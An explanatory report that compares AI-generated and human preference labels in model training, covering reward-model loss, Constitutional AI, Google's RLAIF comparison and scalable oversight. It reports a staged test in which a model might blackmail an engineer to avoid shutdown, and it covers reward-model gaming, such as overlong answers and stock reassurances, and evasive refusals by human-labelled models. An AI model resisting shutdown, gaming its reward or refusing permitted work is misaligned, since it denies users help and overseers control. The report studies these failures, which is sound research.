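# AI feedback in model training: cheaper labels versus oversight of tasks humans cannot judge

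## What AI feedback is, and two things claimed for it

AI feedback means having one AI model rate another model's answers and then training on the ratings. Developers of language models used to pay people to do the rating. A rater read two answers to the same question and marked the better one, and developers used many of these judgments to train the model towards answers that people liked. Since 2022, AI models have taken over much of the rating.

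People who favour AI feedback make two claims for it. The first is that ratings from a model cost less, arrive sooner and vary less than ratings from people. The second is that a model can supervise work that people cannot judge at all. Both are often described as "scalable", but they need different evidence. A model that agrees with human raters about which of two summaries reads better may save a company a great deal of money, but that agreement is a poor guide to whether the model can find the flaw in an argument that none of those raters could follow.

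### How human ratings train a model

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this early stage, produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to executive orders, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

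It is hard to train a model to answer well because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by asking people to compare two answers. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book.

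OpenAI set the usual order of training steps in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers, so that it answers at all. Then they have it produce two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a current source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

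The label records only which answer the person preferred, not whether they preferred it because it was correct, longer or polite. Developers therefore need many labels before a pattern emerges, and they try to get several from each reading. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

Next the developers train a reward model on the labels. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra part that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the labelled pairs:

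loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, "preferred" is the answer the rater picked, and "rejected" is the other one. The reward model is r, and r(x, preferred) is the score it gives the preferred answer. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, e^r, where r is its score, and that a rater picks an answer with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the preferred answer's strength gives σ of the difference in scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice.

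Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2.0 and the Zuma answer at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the sigmoid would give 0.18 and the loss would be 1.70. Training changes the model most on pairs like this second one, where the scores contradict the label. Adding ten to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

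In the last step, no person needs to read anything. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. They do this because the reward model only approximates human opinion, and training for high scores tends to produce answers that it overrates. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overly long answers that score well but that people rate poorly.

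### The one step that changes

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the person who picks between the two answers with an AI judge. Developers give the judge the prompt, both answers and instructions on what to look for, and it chooses the better answer. The reward model, the loss and the reinforcement learning stay the same. In their notation, Liu and colleagues replace the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. They add that everything then depends on how closely the two probabilities match and on how the judge's bias affects the model trained on its labels.

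The rest of the procedure can do little about a bad label. The loss contains no symbol for who made the label or whether it is right. If an AI judge had picked Zuma, the same formula would have pushed the scores just as hard in the wrong direction.

People still write the judge's instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a developer no longer pays for large numbers of human labels but comes to depend on the principles the developer wrote down, or on whatever the judge learned in its own training. Under RLAIF, the labels and the standard of correctness therefore often come from different sources.

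Human and AI raters also make different kinds of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Noise is random error, which averages out. If 25 raters each pick the right answer 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time. Bias is systematic error, so it remains however many labels are averaged. A judge that always picks the longer answer will pick it all 25 times, and the other 24 labels add no information to the first. The reward model then learns to score longer answers higher, and the language model learns to write them.

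*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) draws the same contrast and warns that a judge with flawed principles will instil the flaws "consistently and efficiently". The value of consistency, one of the selling points of AI labels, therefore depends on the judge's principles. The rule of thumb may be too generous to human raters, though, because they share habits too, and a taste for long, courteous answers could well be one of them.

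### What would test each claim

The first claim, which this report calls the label-volume claim, is that AI feedback supplies cheaper, faster and more consistent labels for tasks that people can judge. The price advantage is hard to dispute. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those rates, 100,000 labels cost about $100,000 or more from people and under $1,000 from a model. A fair comparison would also include the cost of writing and testing the AI judge's instructions and checking its work, but that cost would have to be very large to close a hundredfold gap.

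The quality of AI labels is harder to measure than their price. One way is to give the same pairs of answers to the AI judge and to competent human raters and count how often they agree. People disagree with one another about matters of taste, so the judge should be held to the rate at which humans agree, not to perfect agreement. If two careful raters agree on 75 pairs out of 100, a judge that agrees with each of them on 74 is doing about as well as a third person would. The pattern of disagreements also matters. Scattered ones do limited harm, but the same number would shape the finished model if they all favoured confident answers over hesitant ones. A more direct test trains one model on human labels and another on AI labels, and asks people which model's answers they prefer.

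The oversight claim is that AI feedback gives reliable supervision of tasks people cannot judge. Agreement with human raters is useless as a test of this claim, because the premise is that those raters are unreliable, and a judge that agreed with them would share their mistakes. The test needs a task that the supervisor cannot judge unaided and ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the judge. The ground truth might come from experts who take no part until the end, an answer key, or a program that can check the result. Researchers can then see whether supervision is more accurate with AI help than without it.

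Even a good result does not settle the claim about oversight, because every such experiment uses tasks where somebody knows the answer, and the claim matters most where nobody does. Extending the result to those tasks requires an argument that a method that works for laypeople, when experts can check the results, would also work for experts when nobody can check theirs.

Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI introduced the term RLAIF and made both claims. Many later writers have kept the two claims together, partly because of the history of a phrase.

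### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used "scalable oversight" to describe a problem of limited human attention. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's designers care about how happy the user would be "if the user spent a few hours looking at the result in detail". Nobody can spend that long on every training run, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot trained on these signals may learn to push the mess under the rug.

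The user in this example can judge the office by inspecting it thoroughly, but that takes too much time to do often. The remedies that Amodei and colleagues discuss therefore aim to make good use of limited human time. In one, the robot receives its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, though its performance on all of them counts. It has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and when they stop doing so. In another, the robot can request an inspection when one would be most informative.

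Six years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. They wanted supervision that stays effective after models reach roughly human ability. They cite the 2016 paper for the term, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote both papers, but the problem is now different. The supervisor lacks knowledge that the model has, and a few more hours with the result may not help. Bowman and colleagues therefore used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021, in which non-experts supervise and experts check the outcome afterwards.

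The older meaning persisted, even in that paper. One of the two tasks in its experiment gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They lacked only time. The other task used specialist exam questions, which many participants lacked the knowledge to answer.

Surveys of the field use both senses, linking RLAIF sometimes to one and sometimes to the other. Tie (2025), in *Large Language Models Post-training*, presents it as a source of "more scalable, lower-cost preference data" where human labels are scarce, costly or inconsistent. This is the label-volume claim, and "scalable" here means that a developer can get more of the same kind of data for less money. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, instead list RLAIF as a type of scalable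 oversight, alongside breaking tasks into parts and staging debates between models. They want scalable oversight for tasks so complex that even human experts cannot label them reliably.

Their classification assumes that a model can reliably label tasks that experts cannot, which the oversight claim has to establish. The experts' unreliability is not evidence that a model can do better. *AI Alignment* (2023), another survey, concedes that for some tasks, evaluating an answer is not necessarily simpler than producing one, and that splitting up such tasks and adding AI assistance may then not yield a usable training signal.

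Other writers keep the two problems apart. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 safety papers by AI companies, 31 of them on improving human feedback, and treats scalable oversight and the expense of gathering enough human feedback as separate limits of RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* separates them more sharply. It says that RLAIF changes where the labels come from, while scalable oversight "operates one level up" and concerns whether people and models working together can supervise problems on which people alone do badly. This distinction seems clearer. Changing who supplies the labels may help with oversight, but that claim needs its own evidence.

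### Too many answers, or answers too hard

How much the distinction matters in practice depends on whether human time or human ability to judge runs short first. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected that discussions of scalable oversight focus on the wrong case, a very powerful system whose actions have subtle properties that no human could grasp. Shlegeris argued that the more central case is a system that takes too many actions for people to investigate each one fully, even though they would understand any of them after enough investigation. Oversight techniques would then be useful for getting more quality out of each hour of human time.

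Suppose an AI agent submits a change to a large codebase. A reviewer can read the code and the log of everything the agent did, and run the tests. The reviewer only needs to know how good this solution is, not what the best possible one would be. Given a week, a competent engineer could probably tell whether the change is sound and whether it opens a security hole, but the reviewer has twenty minutes and forty more changes waiting.

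A project that has to oversee many actions can spend only a small fraction of its total budget on the labour of reviewing each one. An action can therefore be too subtle for the review it gets, even if a more thorough review that somebody could in principle pay for would be enough. Shlegeris thought this especially likely for early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. Shlegeris also granted that some actions are so subtle that checking one would use up the entire budget, in which case there is no practical difference between "too expensive" and "impossible".

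More time also helps some reviewers more than others. It helps the engineer who has not yet looked much more than a layperson with a disputed X-ray, who would have to learn radiology first.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before models produce work that experts cannot understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer review comments per line, with far fewer still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. They also cite an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as saying that staff now have no choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first one wrote. According to roon, people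 were still reading the code a generation or so of models earlier.

Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, since cleaner code would also draw fewer comments. Reviewing code is also a different job from labelling answers for training, so the figures apply to AI feedback only by analogy, though the analogy is close. Roon's colleagues had a model do the reading because there was too much to read, which is the same kind of reason as having too many answers to label. Nothing in the remark suggests that anyone had first shown that the second copy could judge the first soundly.

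If the main problem is that there are too many labels for people to check, developers can pay people to check a random sample of the AI judge's labels slowly and well. Suppose a careful check takes three hours. Checking 100,000 labels would take 300,000 hours, which no one will fund, but 400 checks take 1,200 hours and give the judge's error rate to within about five percentage points. Rare errors are harder to rule out. If all 400 labels pass, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, or 750 bad labels in the full set, and a few of those might be the ones that matter. A sample offers no such protection when people cannot judge the answers however much is spent, because the people checking the sample cannot judge them either.

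### Three situations

What an experiment on AI feedback can support depends on how well people could have done the judging themselves.

Some tasks are easy for people to judge, such as the question about the South African president or a choice between two short summaries of an article the rater has just read. On these tasks, researchers can check an AI judge against human ratings at low cost. If the AI judge matches the human ratings, that supports the label-volume claim but is not evidence for or against the oversight claim.

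Sometimes people could judge the output, but doing so would be expensive. Examples are the cleaned office, the long story read under a time limit, and most of the software changes in Shlegeris's argument. Researchers can establish the ground truth for a sample through slow, careful human work. If an AI judge does well when checked against that sample, this is evidence for the label-volume claim where labels are expensive to make. The judge has also made limited supervision go further, which is what Amodei and colleagues mean by scalable oversight.

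Sometimes people cannot judge an answer however long they take, and only these cases really test the oversight claim. Whether people can judge depends largely on who they are, since a clinician may immediately spot bad medical advice that a layperson would accept. Researchers use this difference by choosing non-experts as supervisors and then bringing in an expert to check the results. When even experts cannot judge, ground truth has to come from something else, such as a mechanical check or the eventual outcome, and for many questions neither is available when the label is needed.

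## Constitutional AI: harmlessness labels written by a model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLAIF and applied it to harmful requests, such as a user asking how to break into a neighbour's wifi. It described an assistant that learned to be helpful from human labels and to be harmless entirely from a model's labels. Bai and colleagues worked at Anthropic, which still trains its Claude models with methods developed from Constitutional AI.

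### Two reasons for AI supervision

The authors use the phrase "scaling supervision" for techniques in which AI helps people supervise AI with less but better human input. They want such techniques partly because supervision by a model may take less work than collecting human feedback, which would let people concentrate on a small amount of high-quality oversight. They also argue that AI systems already match or beat people at some tasks, and that developers will need ways to oversee these systems. Their example is a program that mastered chess and shogi by playing against itself.

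The first reason is the label-volume claim and the second is the oversight claim. On oversight, Bai and colleagues say that AI supervision may work for powerful systems if the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to the supervised system's, and if the supervisor "remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints".

A judge that has fallen behind the model it evaluates will miss the flaw in a clever answer. If it has kept up but acquired different goals, it may detect the flaw and still rate the answer highly. People would struggle to notice either failure, because they rely on the judge for answers they cannot follow themselves. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* also warns that automating more decisions could obscure how models reach them, which is one reason its authors experimented with having models write out their reasoning.

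### Critique, revision and comparison

The method has two stages, and only the second is RLAIF. The researchers began with a model trained only for helpfulness, using human labels. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack.

The researchers then instructed the model to identify what was harmful about its answer. It wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next, they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised against the hack. They repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 pairs of instructions at random each time. They call these instructions principles, and the whole set a constitution.

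People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts while trying to get earlier models to say something harmful, and a model wrote the rest. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the language model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would remain helpful.

In the second stage, this newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. An AI judge then received the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle from a separate set of 16. The judge was usually a language model trained only to continue text. One principle was to choose the less harmful answer but avoid any that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Another was to choose the answer that sounded more like Martin Luther King or Gandhi.

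With one comparison per prompt, the judge produced 182,831 harmlessness labels. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both. The written principles therefore replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The reinforcement learning that followed was the same as in RLHF.

The researchers set the standard of harmlessness, though loosely. They say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and many of the principles use words such as "harmful", "ethical" and "wise" without defining them. The judge had to interpret these words using what it had learned from its training text. An experiment on the revision stage suggests that this background had a large influence. Using more principles did not make the revised answers significantly more or less harmless, as scored by a reward model trained on human labels. The researchers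 kept all 16 because using more principles made the answers more varied, which helps in reinforcement learning.

### How much confidence to put in a label

A human rater in the usual procedure picks A or B. A language model also gives a probability for each option, and Bai and colleagues put those probabilities into the labels. Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, with the remainder spread over other words. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.75 and 0.25. The loss for training the reward model extends naturally to such a label:

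loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Here p is the judge's rescaled probability for A, and d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. When p is 1, this is the ordinary loss for a pair in which the rater preferred A. For any p between 0 and 1, the loss is smallest when σ(d) = p, or equivalently d = log(p/(1 − p)). A label of 0.75 therefore pulls d towards about 1.1, and a label of 0.99 pulls it towards about 4.6.

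These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The authors suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that an answer it rated 75 per cent likely to be the better one was better about 75 per cent of the time.

The judge's probabilities were no longer well calibrated when it reasoned in writing before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probability for that response was close to 1 however doubtful the case. Models trained on such labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 20 and 80 per cent, which helped slightly, and then to between 40 and 60 per cent, which helped more. At 60 per cent, the target difference in scores is only about 0.4. Because nearly all the original probabilities were close to 0 or 1, the tighter limit turned most labels into either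 40 or 60 per cent, which preserved the judge's choice but almost no information about its original confidence.

The researchers chose the range of 40 to 60 per cent by trying several settings and keeping the one that seemed to give better answers, not by deriving it from the theory of preference labels. They could do this because they could tell a better answer from a worse one. On a task whose answers nobody could evaluate, they would have had no such guide for correcting an overconfident judge.

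### What the tests found

Before training anything on AI labels, the researchers checked whether language models could pick the better of two answers. They used 438 pairs that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked. Of these, 221 came from earlier work, and models already got well over 90 per cent right. The other 217 were new and harder, and mostly concerned subtle kinds of harm.

On the full set, the researchers compared AI judges with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The larger judges were considerably more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning, and averaging over five separate attempts improved accuracy a little more. Based on the trend across model sizes, the researchers expected judges with more than 52 billion parameters, the size of their largest model, to be competitive with those reward models. This forecast was encouraging enough to justify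 trying AI labels in training.

The main test used crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks. Each held a conversation with the assistant and at every turn chose between answers from two models. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Only the differences between Elo scores have meaning.

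The model trained on AI harmlessness labels was significantly more harmless than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. When the judge wrote out its reasoning, the resulting model was slightly more harmless still and slightly less helpful.

The models also differed in how they answered questions such as why prisons are full of Black and Brown people. The model trained on human harmlessness labels gave an apology and a refusal, while the one trained on AI labels gave an answer about racial bias in policing, charging and sentencing.

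Training the AI-labelled model for too long could make it overly harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or make it add the same reassurance to most of its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is the usual result of training a model hard to maximise a reward model's scores. A comforting phrase that raises the score on one answer will raise it on thousands of others, whether or not the person needs comforting. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but somebody first had to read the replies and notice the problem.

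### The graders had new instructions

A change in labelling instructions complicated the comparison between the human-labelled and AI-labelled models. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels for its earlier work, it asked people only which answer was more harmless. A refusal to discuss the subject is about as harmless as an answer can be, so the labels probably rewarded evasion, and the human-labelled model learned to evade. For the final test in 2022, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful and open answer when two were similarly harmless, which meant grading the human-labelled model by a rule that contradicted its training data.

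The AI-labelled model did not have this problem. In the first stage, it was trained on revised answers that were rarely evasive, and under several of its principles the judge had to choose answers that were helpful or thoughtful as well as harmless.

Bai and colleagues disclose the change and think it affected their scores. In Anthropic's earlier paper, a model trained only to be helpful had scored far below the human-labelled model on harmlessness. The gap was much smaller under the new instructions, because the penalty for evasion lowered the human-labelled model's score and raised the helpful-only model's. The human-labelled model's harmlessness score also fell in the later stages of its training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming increasingly evasive.

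A second measure in the paper supports this suspicion. Crowdworkers had separately rated, from 0 to 4, how successfully they had got a model to say something harmful. The researchers trained a model to predict those ratings and applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 prompts. By this measure, the human-labelled model became steadily less harmful during training. The authors caution that people may use such a scale differently from one another, but the scale had no rule that counted evasion as a fault.

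Separating the effects of the rater and the instruction would take four models, each trained on labels from a different combination of rater (human or AI) and instruction (old or new). The paper has human labels made under the old instruction and AI labels made under principles closer to the new one. The two models also started reinforcement learning from different points, and Anthropic had changed the companies that supplied its crowdworkers between collecting the old labels and running the new test. The instruction probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but the data are not enough to determine how much. Google researchers later compared the two kinds of label more directly.

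The changed instruction does show one advantage of AI labels. Bai and colleagues wanted to alter an assistant's goals without collecting new human feedback each time. With an AI judge, they could rewrite a few sentences and have the model label everything again, whereas with people they would have had to pay for a new set of labels, which at Lambert's 2026 prices would cost at least a hundred times as much. The cost and speed of AI feedback are a strong argument for it, even if human workers given the same new instruction would have produced an equally good assistant.

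### Bad critiques and better answers

The first stage of the method appears to give a model practice at finding flaws, a skill it would need to help oversee tasks that humans cannot judge. But Bai and colleagues read samples from the largest model and found that its criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. The revised answers were still generally less harmful than the originals.

One example in the Constitutional AI paper begins with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model's first answer suggested going at a busy time and taking small items. Its first critique correctly noted that this encouraged a crime, and the revision advised against stealing and mentioned food banks. In its second critique, the model described the revised answer as perfect, but then revised it anyway. In the fourth round, it wrote that talk of illegality might be too intense for young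 children, though nobody in the conversation had mentioned a child. One of the 16 pairs of instructions concerns suitability for children, and the random draw had probably selected it for that round.

The first revision was already harmless, as was the final answer, and the later critiques contributed little. The instruction to revise already included removing harmful content. When the researchers asked for a revision without a critique, the large models did about as well, and only the small ones noticeably benefited from writing a critique first.

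The authors kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That depends on whether the critique is accurate and whether the revision follows from it, and the samples give reason to doubt both. In this experiment a bad critique did little damage, because anyone could read the final answer and see that it no longer helped a thief. A bad critique would matter much more where people had to rely on it to learn what was wrong with an answer, as in later experiments that gave AI critiques to human raters.

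### What people could already judge

The evidence that the AI labels worked came from crowdworkers who compared the finished models, so the main result depends on those workers being able to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Crowdworkers had also supplied the human labels for the baseline and many of the harmful prompts.

A smaller test in the paper relied even more directly on human judgment. The researchers asked language models to identify harmful behaviour in 254 conversations. They included only conversations that both the original crowdworker and an independent reviewer had given the lowest or highest possible harm score. This tested whether models could recognise cases that people found clear, and larger models did better.

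Some harms are harder to see. A layperson can tell that an assistant has agreed to explain how to make anthrax, but probably not whether the instructions would work. They might also prefer an answer about medication that sounds calm and careful but gives a dangerously wrong dose. Crowdworkers would miss that error too, so the crowdworker test could not show whether the AI judge had caught it.

The experiment therefore supports the paper's first reason for AI supervision but leaves the second untested. The judge and the assistant belonged to the same series of models, so the assistant was never far more capable than its supervisor. If the judge had drifted from what the researchers wanted, people could have seen this in the assistant's replies, as they did with the repeated reassurances.

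This fits the aim that Bai and colleagues stated near the end of the paper, which was "not to remove human supervision entirely" but to make it more efficient, transparent and targeted. That aim is close to the 2016 sense of scalable oversight. They also hoped that models would eventually reason about subtle and hidden risks, and they expected that developers could one day do without human labels for helpfulness too. But they warned that if developers need less human feedback, they can more easily release systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

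### How Anthropic uses a constitution in 2026

Anthropic kept using a written standard but gradually changed its content and the training method. In a June 2024 post quoted by Willison (2024), the company described a variant meant to give Claude a particular character. Claude wrote user messages relevant to a trait, produced several answers to each, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the rankings. Claude generated all the data, but the company called choosing and adjusting the traits "relatively hands-on".

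In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a document of more than 80 pages. *Claude's new constitution*, the post that announced it, explains that the company had come to think models apply a standard better in unfamiliar situations if it is explained to them, and that rules without reasons can go wrong when a model follows them too rigidly. Anthropic kept a few fixed rules for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

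*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. Such a model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The overtrained model of 2022 had picked up a similar habit of giving stock reassurances.

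The change makes the labels harder to check. In 2022 the researchers wanted a short list partly so that people could see what they were training for. An outsider can tell whether a judge applied a single sentence correctly much more easily than whether a ranking follows from 80 pages that ask for good judgment. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on judgment gives up some predictability and makes behaviour harder to evaluate.

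Anthropic still uses AI feedback to train Claude. The company says that Claude uses the constitution to generate many kinds of training data, including example conversations, answers that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings most closely resemble the 2022 harmlessness labels. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and all other training should be consistent with it.

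People still provide ratings. Anthropic's notice on model training lists prepared examples, human feedback and ratings, and training on principles as ways to make a model helpful and safe. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that crowdworkers help improve the company's models by choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour. The passage on their work gives no numbers, so it does not show how labelling is divided between people and models.

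Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the newer training in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in staged tests, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, and used an AI judge to filter out bad examples. This reduced the average rate of harmful actions only from 22 to 15 per cent.

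Filtering the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's RLHF data came from ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. A reward model that is useful on the kind of answers it was trained on can evidently still supervise a new kind of task poorly.

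Training worked much better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Claude drafted an answer, reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit it. Training on the rewritten answers reduced the rate of harmful actions to about 1 per cent, compared with 19 per cent without the rewriting step. This step closely resembles the 2022 revisions, but uses a passage of explanation instead of a one-line principle.

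The improvement carried over from giving advice to taking actions, which is an encouraging sign that training on easy cases can affect behaviour in harder ones. People could still judge these harder cases, however, because anyone who reads the transcript can see that the model has threatened to expose an affair. Kutasov and colleagues say that one remaining problem is how to ensure that the rewards in reinforcement learning are consistent with the constitution.

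## Google's comparison of AI labels with human labels

The Constitutional AI experiment changed both the rater and the instructions, so it could not show which change mattered. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had a model label pairs of answers that people had already labelled, then trained a separate model on each set of labels. Human raters liked the two models' answers about equally on two tasks, and the model trained on AI labels did better on the third.

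### The same pairs, labelled twice

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. The human labels for summarising came from a set of about 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had published in 2020. Those for the other two tasks came from Anthropic's early work on RLHF, with more than 40,000 training pairs for each.

In one of the Reddit posts, the writer bought a used computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr, and their mother wants the computer returned. The summary from a model trained without reinforcement learning left out the prices. The summary from the model trained with AI labels included more detail, such as the shared family card used for part of the purchase, but it gave the computer's price as 7,000 kr. Anyone who reads the post can see both the improvement and the mistake.

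The AI judge was PaLM 2 Large, the largest of three versions of a Google language model used in the study. The researchers trained copies of the smallest version, PaLM 2 Extra Small. For summaries, they defined coherence, accuracy and coverage in the judge's prompt and asked the judge to explain which summary was better. They then added the explanation to the prompt and recorded how likely the judge was to answer "1" or "2". They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results.

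The rest of the training was nearly identical for both sets of labels. The labelling instructions differed somewhat, because the human labellers had followed OpenAI's or Anthropic's guidelines and the AI judge followed Google's prompts. For summaries, though, the prompt closely resembled the guidelines that human labellers receive.

For the final test, the researchers prepared about 2,000 sets of answers, each containing several models' answers to one prompt. Three people rated each set, which gave about 18,000 ratings of single answers. For summaries and helpfulness, the raters ranked the answers from best to worst, with no ties. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank.

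### What the raters preferred

The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning. A win rate of 50 per cent means raters had no overall preference. The columns marked "equal length" give the researchers' estimate of the win rate if both answers had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled model over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
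| Human-labelled model over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI-labelled over human-labelled model | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The correction for length matters most for summaries. The AI-labelled model's summaries averaged 164 characters, the human-labelled model's 161 and the baseline's 132, and raters often favour longer answers. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicted raters' choices from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. The AI-labelled model's win rate against the baseline fell from 71% to 59%. The human-labelled model's also fell by 12 percentage points, so the comparison between the two hardly changed. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes that the curve captures how length affects people's choices.

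In the uncorrected figures, no difference between the AI-labelled and human-labelled models was statistically significant. The comparisons could still have missed a small advantage for human labels, though probably not a large one. Even if all 2,000 instances had gone into one comparison, with one vote each, the margin of error would have been about two percentage points either way, and the researchers divided them among several comparisons.

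On the harmlessness task, raters judged 88 per cent of the AI-labelled model's answers harmless, against 76 per cent for the human-labelled model and 64 per cent for the baseline. Correcting for length widened the gap slightly, to 91, 78 and 64 per cent. In the Constitutional AI test, Anthropic's crowdworkers had marked down evasive answers, which hurt the human-labelled model. Google's raters had no rule against evasiveness, so such a rule cannot explain this result. A bland refusal counts as harmless under Google's test, so the 88 per cent does not measure how many answers were also useful.

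Lee and colleagues also read some of the summaries. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age of 20 for a writer who had not given one. The model trained on AI labels was sometimes less fluent, and it ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" although the posts had not asked this. When people rated 70 pairs for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were too small to be significant.

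### What a label costs

The paper puts the cost of an AI label at less than a tenth of the cost of a human one. For the AI label, its authors used OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, although their own judge was PaLM 2. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of a word. An average call used 830 tokens of input and 61 of output:

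830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000 = $0.0286

An AI label took two model calls, one for each order of the summaries, and cost about $0.06. A human label would cost about $0.67, based on Google Cloud's labelling price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words for a post and its two summaries.

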